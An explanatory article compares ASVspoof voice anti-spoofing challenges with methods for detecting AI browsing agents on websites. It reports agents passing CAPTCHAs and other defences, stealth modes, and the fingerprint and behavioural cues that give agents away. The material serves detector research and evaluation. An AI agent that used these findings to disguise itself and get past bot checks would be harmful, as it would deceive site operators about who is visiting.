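# Testing detectors that tell AI agents from humans: lessons from speaker anti-spoofing evaluations

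## What voice-spoofing detectors and agent detectors do

Speaker anti-spoofing systems detect speech that has been synthesised, converted from another voice or replayed from a recording, then passed off as a real person's live voice. Since 2015 researchers have compared their detectors in the ASVspoof challenges, a series of shared public evaluations (ASV stands for automatic speaker verification). Websites, survey companies and online platforms now have a similar, newer problem. They want to distinguish human visitors from AI agents, which are programs driven by a language model that browse, click and type to carry out a task. Software that does this is called an agent detector. Agent detectors also need testing, and speech researchers have spent a decade learning how such tests go wrong.

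### Speaker verification and the attacks on it

A speaker verification system checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A bank might run one on its telephone line to compare a caller's speech with the voice on file under the name the caller gives. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three stages in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*. In training, a model learns from a large collection of voices which features separate one speaker from another. In enrolment, each customer supplies several voice samples, which the system turns into a stored reference, nowadays a list of numbers called an embedding. In recognition, the system turns the caller's speech into an embedding as well and accepts the caller if the two embeddings are similar enough.

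None of these steps checks that a living person is speaking. The system measures resemblance to a voice, so a good enough imitation passes.

Researchers usually count four kinds of attack, as in *ASVspoof 2019* (2019): impersonation, replay, speech synthesis and voice conversion. Anti-spoofing work mostly leaves out impersonation, in which one person mimics another, because a mimic produces natural human speech with no technical trace to detect.

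Replay takes the least skill. The attacker records the victim and plays the recording to the system. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which attackers strung together recorded digits. The share of impostor attempts that the verifier accepted rose from 1% to 89% for male voices and from 5% to 100% for female voices.

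Speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, generates a voice from written text. Early systems joined recorded fragments of speech and sounded artificial, but systems that use neural networks now sound much closer to a human speaker. Some current systems can also clone a voice, which means they take a sample of a person's speech and read any text aloud in that person's voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) reports that a few seconds of audio are enough.

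Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. The attacker talks, and software makes the speech sound more like the victim while keeping the words. Sahidullah and colleagues describe a test of five verifiers against converted speech. All five were vulnerable, even though listeners could easily recognise the speech as artificial. The most resistant verifier went from accepting 3% of false attempts to accepting more than 17%.

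People have since become poor at recognizing fake speech too. In one large online experiment that Sun and colleagues review, listeners spotted it about 73% of the time. In another, which used voice clones from a commercial system, listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A countermeasure is the detector that protects the verifier. It takes one utterance and outputs one number, a score. The higher the score, the more likely the utterance is bona fide, the field's term for real speech from a person. In the classic design that Sahidullah and colleagues set out, engineers build one statistical model of natural speech and one of spoofed speech, and the score is the difference between two logarithms:

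score = log p(X | natural) − log p(X | spoofed)

Here X is the set of acoustic measurements from successive short slices of the recording, and p(X | natural) is the probability density that the natural-speech model gives to those measurements. A positive score means that the natural model fits the recording better. Many newer countermeasures, including the two baselines whose results appear in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), use a neural network that works directly on the sound wave, but they still output a single score.

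Someone must set a threshold before a score can be used to classify an utterance. The system treats the utterance as bona fide if its score reaches the threshold and as spoofed otherwise. It can wrongly accept a spoofed utterance or reject a bona fide one, just as an agent detector can mistake an agent for a human or a human for an agent.

| Error | With a voice | On a website | Name in the ASVspoof papers |
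|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection | The countermeasure rejects a real person's live speech | The site treats a person as an agent | Miss |
| False acceptance | The countermeasure accepts spoofed speech as real | The site treats an agent as a person | False alarm |

The last column confuses newcomers. The speech papers treat real speech as the thing the system is looking for, so rejecting a real voice is a "miss" and accepting a fake is a "false alarm". This is the reverse of how the term is used for a burglar alarm, where a false alarm means the bell rings when there is no burglar.

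Raising the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a countermeasure scores ten bona fide utterances and five spoofed ones, with these invented results:

| Utterances | Scores |
|---|---|
| Bona fide (10) | 3.1, 2.6, 2.4, 1.9, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, −0.2, −0.8 |
| Spoofed (5) | 1.4, 0.1, −0.5, −1.3, −2.2 |

Each threshold gives two error rates, the fraction of bona fide scores below it and the fraction of spoofed scores at or above it.

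| Threshold | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 of 10 = 0% | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| 0.0 | 2 of 10 = 20% | 2 of 5 = 40% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 10 = 20% | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| 1.0 | 4 of 10 = 40% | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| 2.0 | 7 of 10 = 70% | 0 of 5 = 0% |

At a threshold of 0.5, both rates are 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. A lower EER is better, and a detector that separated the groups perfectly would score 0%. Each rate is a share of its own group, so adding more fakes of the same quality would not change the EER. In a real test, the two rates change in small steps and can cross without ever being equal, in which case evaluators interpolate.

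The EER also works for a speaker verifier, with same-speaker and different-speaker trials in place of real and spoofed utterances. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) uses it to grade systems that try to recognise people from recordings altered by voice-disguising software. The verifier that the ASVspoof 5 organisers used had an EER of about 5% when every voice was human, and much higher EERs when the test included spoofed speech. The EER has become the usual headline number for countermeasures, but it can mislead, partly because its threshold is set using the labelled test scores, which the operator of a live detector does not have.

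### How an AI agent uses a website

Most automated visitors to websites have been simpler than agents. A scraper requests the page's code without opening a browser. A scripted browser follows steps a programmer wrote beforehand and tends to stop when something unexpected happens on the page. An agent receives an instruction in ordinary language, such as to book a flight, and works out the steps as it goes.

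OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes an agent's basic loop. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model reasons about what to do next, and the software carries out the chosen click, scroll or keystroke. The loop repeats with a new screenshot until the task is finished or the agent needs the user. Other agents read the page's underlying structure (its Document Object Model, or DOM) instead of screenshots, and some use both (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, *FP-Agent*, 2026). Many agents act on the page through automation software such as Playwright, which programmers originally used for scripted browsers, or through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a control channel built into the browser.

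Where an agent's browser runs matters a good deal for detection. Some agents run on the provider's servers and others on the user's machine. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes an agent that reads pages, clicks and fills in forms inside the user's browser, with the user's existing logins, and no longer needs approval for every action. Its visits reach a website from the user's usual computer and account.

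### Three ways of detecting an agent

Challenges are the oldest approach. The site sets a task, such as a CAPTCHA, that should be easy for people and hard for machines. Proof-of-work is a variant that makes the visitor's computer solve a small calculation, which takes almost no computing for one visitor but a lot for a mass scraper. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built test websites behind various defences and sent six agents to them in January and February 2026. Prosopo, a CAPTCHA, stopped most of the agents, but OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defence and combination of defences when they ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. Anthropic has released stronger models since. An older weakness is that attackers can pay people to solve challenges.

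Fingerprinting examines the visitor's equipment. The internet address shows whether a visit comes from a data centre or a home. The opening message of an encrypted connection (the TLS "Client Hello") lists the options the visiting software supports, in an order that is often characteristic of that software. Code on the page can then read details such as the browser version, screen size and installed fonts. These checks catch agents that make little effort to hide. For example, Wang and colleagues' FP-Agent study found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font, Calibri. Agents on the user's own machine are harder to detect. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Claude for Chrome produced the same three TLS fingerprints as a person using the same version of Chrome, as expected for the same browser. Combining all these kinds of evidence did separate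 every agent from the human visits, but those visits came from only two computers, a very small sample.

Behavioural detection looks at how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. FP-Agent compared seven agents with 56 students doing the same three tasks on a website that recorded every event. Several agents pasted text or filled in the field directly. Skyvern entered a long text all at once except for the last 20 characters, which it typed about 10 milliseconds apart. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Agents also scrolled in jumps, and some went straight to a button without moving the pointer there.

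In practice, the three families overlap. Google's reCAPTCHA often shows no puzzle and judges a visitor from cursor movements, cookies and device history, and version 3 works by comparing a score with a threshold. An agent detector of this kind works like a voice-spoofing countermeasure and can make the same two kinds of error, so one can compute its EER in the same way.

### Where the two problems match

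People try to evade both kinds of detector. Attackers tune their fake voices, and several makers of web agents offer "stealth" modes that disguise the automation. However, Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth modes often made agents easier to spot, because the altered settings contradicted one another. That finding describes agents in early 2026, and developers could use it to improve their disguises.

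The fakes also keep improving, and detectors in both fields share a more basic weakness, which is that they tend to rely on traces left by the tool that made the fake. Many older speech synthesisers used a simplified model of the vocal tract that distorted the phase of the sound wave, the relative timing of its component frequencies. Listeners barely notice phase, but countermeasures could use the distortion to detect fakes. Sahidullah and colleagues point out that a voice converter can carry over natural phase from the attacker's own speech, which probably removes that cue.

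Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found a similar problem on the web. They expected to detect agents by their rhythm of pausing while the model thinks and then acting in a burst. The signal that worked was instead that Playwright, the browser automation tool, does not produce the stream of raw pointer and wheel events that a physical mouse does. It worked even when they replayed recordings of real people's cursor movements. That is impressive, but the agent sessions all used the same model, browser and automation tool, and other agents may not use that tool.

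A detector can only be trained on fakes that already exist. Choudhary and colleagues trained classifiers to separate people from conventional bots, whose data they simulated, and then tested them on agents. A simple neural network misclassified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, and a more elaborate one misclassified 34.5%. A third type of model caught every agent, but the researchers consider this luck, since it relied on signs such as missing scroll events, which the agents happened to share with the simulated bots. The detection gap closed when they added agents to the training data. The FP-Agent comparison needs the same caution, because its classifier recognised all seven agents after being trained on those seven, while Cloudflare, a large web-security company, detected one.

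### Where they differ

An AI agent may be acting lawfully for the person who sent it, whereas someone who plays a cloned voice to a bank's verifier to pass as the customer is attacking it. Synthetic speech also has honest uses, including speaking aids for people with speech impairments. Whether an agent was acting lawfully was at issue in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, which Campbell (2026) traces to November 2025 in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. A lower court had barred the agent from buying things for users on Amazon, but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted that preliminary order. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the court thought Amazon was unlikely to win on its claim that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach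 of computer hacking laws. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that the user accesses the site, through the agent. The judges left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision concerned a preliminary order and is not a final judgment, but it separates the question of whether a visitor is a machine from the question of whether to turn it away. A voice countermeasure can treat these as one question. A survey company may want to exclude every agent because it is paying for human opinions. A shop may want to admit most agents and block only those that buy up tickets for resale. The harm from a false acceptance therefore varies from site to site in a way that it does not for a bank's voice line.

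A person and an agent can also share one visit. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes an agent that hands control back to the user when it gets stuck. OpenAI's agent also did this at login forms and CAPTCHAs, and according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the user can take over, do part of the task and pass it back. This is a problem for challenges because a person may solve the CAPTCHA and the agent may then make every click that follows. It is also a problem for testing because neither "human" nor "agent" is the right label for the whole session. Most speech tests avoid this problem by giving each utterance a single label.

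A speaker verifier starts from a claimed identity and has an enrolled voice to compare. Many websites have neither, because their visitors are anonymous. Even when visitors log in, the check may not help, since an agent working in its user's browser has the right account and password. A faked voice that gets past the countermeasure must still sound enough like the enrolled speaker to pass the verifier, but an agent that gets past its detector may face no further check. The nearest equivalent in speech is a countermeasure working alone, which ASVspoof 5 tested in a separate track. The scenario for that track was a faked recording of someone's voice on social media.

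## What the ASVspoof challenges tested and found, 2015 to 2026

The five ASVspoof challenges took place in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024, and the organisers published their full analysis of the latest one in January 2026. Much of what speech researchers know about how detector tests go wrong comes from these challenges or from people who later analysed the data.

### Before the first challenge

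Researchers began publishing experiments on fooling speaker verifiers around 1999, including the digit-splicing test described earlier. For about the next fifteen years, researchers testing a countermeasure usually had to make their own fake speech. A typical group took an existing collection of speech, ran one or two synthesis or conversion programs over it, trained a detector on some of the output and reported its error rate on the rest.

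This made results very hard to compare. According to *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015), work on voice conversion mostly used recordings from the speaker recognition evaluations of NIST, the US standards institute, while work on synthesis often used read passages from the Wall Street Journal. Algorithms, test rules and error measures also differed within each area. If one group reported an EER of 2% and another reported 5%, a reader couldn't tell whether the first group had a better detector, a cruder fake or cleaner recordings.

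The numbers were also too optimistic, because most groups trained and tested their detector on fakes from the same program. A bank cannot do that, because it does not know what software an attacker will use. Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues add in *ASVspoof* that the same researchers usually built both the fakes and the detector, and that they worked with only a few kinds of attack.

In 2013 speech researchers held a special session on spoofing at Interspeech, a large annual conference. Fingerprint and face recognition already had shared competitions. The session's main conclusion was that speaker verification needed common data, common rules and a common error measure. Wu, Evans and colleagues reviewed the published work in *Spoofing and countermeasures for speaker verification* (2014) and concluded that countermeasures could be effective but that the problem was far from solved. The first challenge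 opened in December 2014. Its organisers got the fake speech from specialists in speech synthesis and voice conversion, so detector builders no longer chose the fakes their detectors were tested on.

Agent detection in 2026 looks a lot like speaker anti-spoofing before 2013. Each of the studies described earlier collected its own visits using its own choice of agents, so nobody can rank their detectors by comparing the published figures.

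### The five editions compared

The challenges all run in much the same way. The organisers publish labelled training and development sets, which participants use to build and tune a countermeasure. The organisers then release an evaluation set without labels, participants send back a score for every utterance, and the organisers work out the error rates. All the speakers in the evaluation set are new, and so are some or all of the attacks.

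The first two editions used the EER as their main measure. The third introduced the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), which counts the errors that a countermeasure and a speaker verifier make together. The fifth used a detection cost function (DCF) that weights the countermeasure's own two error rates by how serious each error is and how common fakes are. Lower values are better on all three measures. For both cost functions, the organisers rank teams by the minimum, which is the value at the threshold that works best on the test data.

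| Edition | Speakers | Attacks | Primary measure | Best result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 106 | 10 synthesis and conversion methods, 5 of them unseen | EER, averaged over attacks | 1.21% | No replayed speech, no noise |
| 2017 | 42 | Replay in 123 combinations of room, playback device and recorder | EER, all attacks pooled | 6.73% | Rooms and devices all varied at once; no link to a verifier |
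| 2019 | 78 | 17 synthesis and conversion methods, 11 of them unseen; 9 kinds of simulated replay | Minimum t-DCF | Synthetic and converted: 0.0069 (EER 0.22%). Replay: 0.0096 (EER 0.39%) | Clean studio speech, simulated rooms |
| 2021 | 67, or 93 in the deepfake task | 13 methods sent over telephone systems; replay in real rooms; over 100 methods in the deepfake task | Minimum t-DCF; EER for deepfakes | Telephone: 0.2177 (EER 1.32%). Replay: 0.6824 (EER 24.25%). Deepfake: EER 15.64% | Few speakers, mostly from one studio collection; attacks not tuned against detectors |
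| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | 1,922 | 32 methods, 16 of them in the evaluation set, including 7 adversarial ones | Minimum DCF for countermeasures alone | 0.2436 (EER 8.61%) with restricted training data; 0.0750 (EER 2.59%) with outside data | Unreliable scores at a preset threshold; only English audiobook speech |

The best results from different years do not show a trend in detector performance. The lowest EER for replay rose from 0.39% in 2019 to 24.25% in 2021 because the organisers had replaced simulated rooms with real ones. The t-DCF figures for those years are not comparable either, because in 2021 the organisers began to include the verifier's own errors, so even a perfect countermeasure would no longer score zero.

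### 2015: synthetic and converted speech

The 2015 data contained real speech from 106 people, all recorded in one sound-damped chamber, and fakes of the same people made with ten methods. Participants received examples of five methods, which the organisers chose because they were easy to run, some with free software. The other five appeared only in the evaluation set. The organisers' verifier had an EER of 0.42% on human voices and an average EER of 29.3% under the ten attacks.

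Sixteen teams submitted results, and twelve had EERs below 1% on the known attacks. Across all teams, the average EER was 3.3% on known attacks and 9.3% on unknown ones. One team had an EER of 0.003% on the known attacks and 5.2% on the unknown ones. The overall winner had a much higher EER on the known attacks, 0.408%, but the lowest on the unknown ones, 2.0%, so choosing a detector by its results on known attacks would have missed the one that did best on unknown attacks.

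For the strongest teams, most of that gap came from a single attack, MaryTTS, a free synthesis program that joins fragments of recorded speech. The other nine methods used a vocoder, which is software that turns a set of acoustic measurements into a sound wave. The runner-up's EER was 0.009% on the other four unknown attacks and 19.6% on MaryTTS. So detectors could easily catch a new attack if it left the same sort of trace as the attacks in the training data. Wu and colleagues point out that the lowest EER on unknown attacks was 671 times the lowest on known ones, but those two figures came from different teams. The winner's own EER was about five times as high on unknown attacks as on known ones.

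The organisers acknowledged that the test had no replay attacks or background noise and did not measure how much a countermeasure helped a verifier. The averaged results also gave each attack its own ideal threshold, whereas a deployed detector has to use one threshold for all attacks. When the organisers recalculated the results with one threshold for all ten attacks, the teams' EERs rose by 65% on average. From 2017, the headline figures pooled all the attacks.

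### 2017: replay

Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues argue in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge* that replay is probably the greatest threat in practice because it is so easy to carry out. They started from RedDots, a collection of short pass-phrases that volunteers around the world, mostly speaker-recognition researchers, had recorded on Android phones. Contributors played the phrases back through equipment of varying quality and recorded them again. This setup favors the attacker, who starts with a digital copy of the victim's speech and does not need to record anyone in secret.

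The replays raised a verifier's EER from 1.76% to 31.46%. Detecting them was also hard. Only 20 of 49 submissions beat the organisers' baseline, which had an EER of 24.77%. The winner reached 6.73% and a late entry 7.00%, but no other submission got below 12%.

The organisers concluded that replayed speech seemed harder to detect than synthetic or converted speech. That may be right, but the 2015 and 2017 tests differed in more than the kind of attack. The real speech in the 2015 test came from a single quiet chamber, while the real speech in the 2017 test came from phones in many different places.

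Because room, playback device and recorder all varied together, the organisers could not say how much each one mattered. Instead, after the event, they sorted the replays into six groups by how the better countermeasures had scored them, so the hard groups were hard partly by definition. Still, the replays made with high-quality devices were the hardest to detect, while a netbook's loudspeaker and a webcam's microphone distorted the sound, which made their replays easier to detect. The level of background noise had no consistent effect.

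The data had faults too, and the organisers later issued a corrected version. Chettri showed in *Voice biometric system security design and analysis of countermeasures for replay attacks* that the recordings contained cues tied to the label, which could be used to manipulate a countermeasure's predictions.

### 2019: neural synthesis and simulated replay

The third edition covered synthesis, conversion and replay in two separate tasks. The logical access task covered synthetic or converted speech fed straight into the system, as over a telephone line, and the physical access task covered recordings replayed in front of the system's microphone.

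By 2019 many of the fakes came from neural networks, and the organisers judged that listeners could not tell the best of them from real speech. One of the hardest attacks to detect used a component originally trained for speaker verification to copy voices, so progress in recognising voices had helped to fake them.

For replay, the organisers tried to separate the factors that had been mixed together in 2017 by using simulation. Software computed how a voice, or a replayed recording of it, would sound in a given room. Three room sizes, three levels of reverberation and three distances from the microphone gave 27 acoustic settings, and three recording distances and three grades of loudspeaker gave nine kinds of replay. The evaluation set used the same categories with new values, so participants knew what sort of variation to expect but not the particular rooms or devices.

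The organisers also ranked teams by the t-DCF for the first time, so that the ranking would reflect how detectors affect a verifier. This produced a different order from ranking by EER. In the logical access task, the seventh-placed team had an EER of 7.42%, while the eighth-placed team had a lower EER of 4.92%.

The winning error rates in *ASVspoof 2019* were very low, but the logical access winner was an outlier. Its EER was 0.22%, while the runner-up's was 1.86% and a large share of the teams fell between 5% and 10%. The winning entry combined several detectors, and the same team's best single detector did much worse. For replay, a single detector came close to the best combined one. The organisers suggested that this was because simulated replays vary less than the many kinds of speech synthesis and voice conversion.

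Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) later found that a few specific attacks or acoustic environments dominated the results, so a team's overall figure depended heavily on which attacks the organisers had happened to include. The replay result was even less reliable. Simulating replays had made the causes easier to study, but countermeasures generally did worse on replays recorded in real rooms than on simulated ones, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *ASVspoof 2021*.

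### 2021: telephone lines, real rooms and deepfakes

The organisers released no new training data for the fourth edition. Participants trained their detectors on the clean speech from 2019, then were tested on speech sent through telephone systems, recorded in real rooms or stored as compressed audio files. Participants could degrade their training data with noise samples and compression software, but could not add outside speech. These conditions are much closer to those a company faces after installing a detector, when it cannot control the input.

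In the telephone task, the organisers sent real speech and new fakes, made with the 13 attacks from the 2019 evaluation set, through actual phone connections. Some calls ran over the internet from France to Italy or Singapore, and others started on a mobile phone in Spain and crossed the public network. The best EER was 1.32%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that countermeasures are robust to transmission. That seems fair, but the task mainly tested whether a phone line makes a detector less accurate. The attacks were already two years old, and researchers knew what was in the 2019 evaluation set, although the rules forbade training on it.

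Countermeasures did badly on the replay task. The organisers made recordings in nine real rooms, with three types of microphone at each of six positions, and the best countermeasure had an EER of 24.25%. This figure is hard to interpret because the "real" speech also came from a loudspeaker, a high-quality one that stood in for a live person. Countermeasures therefore had to distinguish one playback from another, and their error rate with live speakers could well be different.

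The new deepfake task concerned fakes posted online to deceive listeners. It involved no verifier, so the organisers went back to the EER. They used more than 100 methods of generating speech, applied the kinds of compression that media files undergo, and drew some of the speech from collections they did not disclose during the challenge. For six weeks, teams could submit scores up to three times a day and have them marked on a small part of the data. The best EER fell from 11.6% to 0.10% in that time. Each team then made one final submission, marked on the rest of the data, and the best EER was 15.64%.

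*ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the collapse to overfitting: teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the practice data. The final data contained attacks, recording conditions and compression methods that the practice data lacked. In the other two tasks, the gap between practice and final results was much smaller.

The first account of this edition lists 48 speakers in the evaluation data for the telephone and replay tasks, while the fuller analysis by Liu and colleagues lists 67. Either number is small, and most of the speakers came from one studio-quality collection that had also supplied the 2019 data.

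### ASVspoof 5: crowdsourced voices and tuned attacks

The fifth edition drew on a collection of English audiobook readings by nearly 2,000 people, each with their own microphone and room, whereas no earlier edition had many more than 100 speakers. The organisers divided the speakers between training, development and evaluation sets, and each set had its own attacks.

The organisers also changed how the attacks were made. In earlier editions they had checked only that the fakes could fool a speaker verifier. This time, one group of contributors built speech synthesisers, and the organisers used the output to train stand-in countermeasures. A second group then cloned voices, tested the clones on the stand-ins and adjusted their software based on the results. Seven of the sixteen attacks in the evaluation set also passed the fake speech through an adversarial filter, which alters the sound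 to mislead a detector or a verifier. The stand-ins had not been trained on the evaluation attacks, so the contributors were not simply tuning against the systems that would take part.

The challenge had two tracks, one testing countermeasures alone and the other testing whole systems that must accept the right person's real voice and reject both fakes and other people. Each track had a closed condition, in which participants could use only the specified data, and an open condition, which allowed outside data and large speech models pre-trained on it, as long as that data did not overlap with the evaluation data.

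Fifty-three teams took part, by the organisers' final count. The organisers supplied two baseline countermeasures that had done well on earlier ASVspoof data, but here Wang and colleagues measured their EERs at 29% and 36%. The best closed entry reached 8.61% and the best open one 2.59%. Most of the strong open entries used a large pre-trained speech model, which is probably the most useful practical result of the series. However, a team's rank may now depend as much on which pre-trained model it started from as on its own work, and the organisers call comparisons between entries built on different models unfair.

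The evaluation set again included MaryTTS, the attack that had raised error rates so much in 2015. It was the hardest attack to detect in the closed condition, ahead of far more modern voice cloners, but among the easiest in the open condition. Of the compression methods, Encodec, which uses a neural network, gave countermeasures the most trouble in both conditions.

In their January 2026 analysis, Wang and colleagues identify two large weaknesses in the winning systems. The first is poor calibration. The winner of the open condition had a DCF of 0.075 at the ideal threshold, but 1.0 at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, the same as a detector that accepted every utterance. The ranking used the minimum DCF, so it did not penalise poor calibration. The second weakness is poor transfer to other data. Four of the top five open teams agreed to run their systems on data from earlier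 editions and on internet recordings of celebrities and politicians. Every EER was above 10%, except for one team's result on the internet recordings.

Some participants questioned the labels. The organisers had put some of the real speech through Encodec as well, which can leave traces similar to those of a speech synthesiser. They still counted this speech as real because they defined a fake by how it was generated, but they accept that the definition needs more discussion. The speakers were also all reading aloud in English, so the data cover only a small part of how people talk.

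### Related challenges and what comes next

Other evaluations have run alongside ASVspoof. The 2022 SASV (spoofing-aware speaker verification) challenge tested systems on rejecting both fakes and impostors, a combined task that became the second track of ASVspoof 5. ADD (Audio Deep synthesis Detection) ran in 2022 and 2023, and SAFE (Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation) followed in 2025. A special session at Interspeech 2025 covered source tracing, which means identifying the tool that made a fake.

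A detector that does well in one of these series may not do well in another. Wang and colleagues trained one detector design on seven combinations of ASVspoof training data and tested it on the first task of ADD 2022, where its EER was never below 24%.

The organisers' analysis contains the most recent ASVspoof results. For future editions, they want more languages and more varied speakers and recording conditions. They may also rank teams by a measure that penalises poorly calibrated scores. They have not given a date for a sixth edition.

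## Deciding what counts as human, agent and bot

Before collecting data, the organizers of a detector test need to write down the classes and what a correct answer would show. This was easy for most of the ASVspoof series, but the line between real and fake speech became less clear in ASVspoof 5, and agent detection has a harder version of the same problem.

### Real speech with the traces of a fake

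A neural audio codec compresses sound using neural networks. Its encoder turns a recording into a short sequence of codes, and its decoder rebuilds the sound from them. Engineers first designed these codecs to save storage and bandwidth, but many speech synthesisers now use them too, with a language model generating the codes and the decoder turning them into a voice. A compressed voice message and a cloned voice can therefore carry the same traces because they came from the same decoder.

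This is why some ASVspoof 5 participants questioned the organisers' decision to keep counting real speech as real after it had passed through Encodec. Wang and colleagues add that noise-reduction software might leave similar traces in real speech. Unlike ASVspoof 5, *CodecFake+* (2025), a dataset of codec-based fakes, uses real speech passed through a codec as a stand-in for fakes.

The choice of label has a large effect on a detector's error rate. Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, trained a detector on fakes from codec-based synthesisers and on ordinary real speech. Its equal error rate (EER) was 24.5% when the real speech in the test had been through Encodec, a neural codec. They then passed about half of the real training speech through Encodec and retrained the detector. The EER fell to about 7% when they labelled that speech real and rose to about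 37% when they labelled it fake.

Labelling codec-processed speech as real can also make detection worse. Mimi is a codec designed mainly for speech synthesis, and when Xiao and colleagues labelled speech passed through Mimi as real, the detector's EER on a synthesiser that uses Mimi rose from 7.5% to about 14%. They recommend the real label for codecs designed for compression and the fake label for codecs designed for synthesis. The evidence for the second recommendation is weaker, because the fake label improved detection of the Mimi-based synthesiser by only 1.3 percentage points in one detector and made it slightly worse in another.

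Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, found the same trade-off in published detectors. They passed real and fake speech from ASVspoof 2019 through seven neural codecs and kept the original labels. The EER of one detector, which had been trained to treat codec traces as fake, rose from 0.15% to an average of 30%. Another, without that training, went from 0.83% to 7.5%. On speech from codec-based synthesisers, however, the first detector's EER was 3.7% and the second's was 42%. The right label for compressed speech depends on the use, so better measurement cannot settle it. A phone service that compresses every call with a neural codec has to count compressed speech as real, or it will reject its own customers.

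### Speech that is partly fake

An attacker can also fake a single word, for example by inserting a synthetic "not" into a real sentence. In *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a collection of partly fake recordings by swapping segments between real and fake utterances from the same speaker. They labelled a whole utterance as fake if it contained even one generated frame. They also labelled shorter stretches, down to 20 milliseconds. In the evaluation data, 90% of whole utterances are fake, but only 38% of the 20-millisecond pieces are.

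Detectors need examples of partly fake speech. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) reports that countermeasures trained on entirely fake utterances became much less reliable on partly fake ones, while training on partly fake speech gave stable results on both. *Spoof Diarization* (2024) introduced the task of identifying when each fake segment occurs and which method produced it.

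Harmless edits make the labels even harder to assign, because joining two genuine recordings leaves a seam, just as inserting synthetic speech does. Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, tested a detector on 500 cases that included both genuine joins and synthetic inserts. After extra training, the detector wrongly flagged fewer genuine joins, but at one of two thresholds it also missed more synthetic inserts. A smaller follow-up confirmed the drop in false flags but did not establish the increase in missed inserts.

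### Why speaker verification has three kinds of trial

In the second track of ASVspoof 5, each trial was a target (the right speaker), a non-target (a different real person) or a spoof, and a system had to accept only the targets. Non-targets need their own class because the countermeasure should pass them as real speech, while the verifier should reject them as the wrong speaker.

Merging non-targets and spoofs, the two kinds of trial a system must reject, would also hide its weaknesses. Suppose a system accepts 2% of non-targets and 40% of spoofs. With equal numbers of each, the merged false acceptance rate is 21%. With nine non-targets for every spoof, it is about 6%, although the system still accepts the same share of each.

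### Tracing a fake to its source

Countermeasures usually put every fake into one class. This is enough for blocking a call, but it does not help an investigator determine whether the same tool produced two fraudulent recordings. *Attacker Attribution of Audio Deepfakes* (2022) made an early case for treating attribution as a separate task, because security teams already use it to understand the threats they face. Wang and colleagues add that linking fakes to a common source could encourage the makers of speech tools to guard them against misuse.

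Source tracing usually starts after someone has established that the speech is not human, according to *Explainability by Design* (2026). Early systems picked the generator from a fixed list. They worked under controlled conditions but failed on new generators, according to *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025). *Source Verification for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) replaces the list with an approach adapted from speaker verification. Its system compares a recording with reference samples and decides whether the same generator made them all.

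### The visitors a website has to tell apart

Websites need more classes than "human" and "machine". Choudhary and colleagues found that a detector trained only on people and scripted bots can mistake agents for people. Several kinds of visitor also fit neither label well.

| Visitor | What chooses the actions | Difficulty for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The person | May still be an unwanted visitor, such as someone paid to post junk |
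| Scripted bot | Rules that a programmer wrote beforehand | Can use the same browser and tools as an agent |
| AI agent | A language model | May work in its user's own browser, with the user's logins |
| Person who delegates part of a visit | The person for some steps, a model for others | No single label fits the whole visit |
| Agent that declares itself | A language model, if the declaration is true | Easy to recognise, so including many of them flatters the detector |

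Two studies from 2026 draw the lines between these visitors differently.

### Identifying which agent is visiting

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) treats agent detection as source tracing. Its classes are people, three traditional web crawlers (programs that follow links and copy pages) and six agents: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Despite the title, the classifier identifies the agent product, not the person who sent the agent.

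The researchers built a website with seven pages of small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. Thirty people completed the tasks once each, and each agent and crawler made 30 visits. The researchers recorded the timing of requests, the details of the encrypted connection, the browser's request headers, and the visitor's behaviour on the page. They then trained a classifier on 29 trials of each type of visitor and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until every trial had served as a test.

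| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 76.7% |
| Request headers | 82.0% |
| Request timing | 85.7% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
| All four | 100% |
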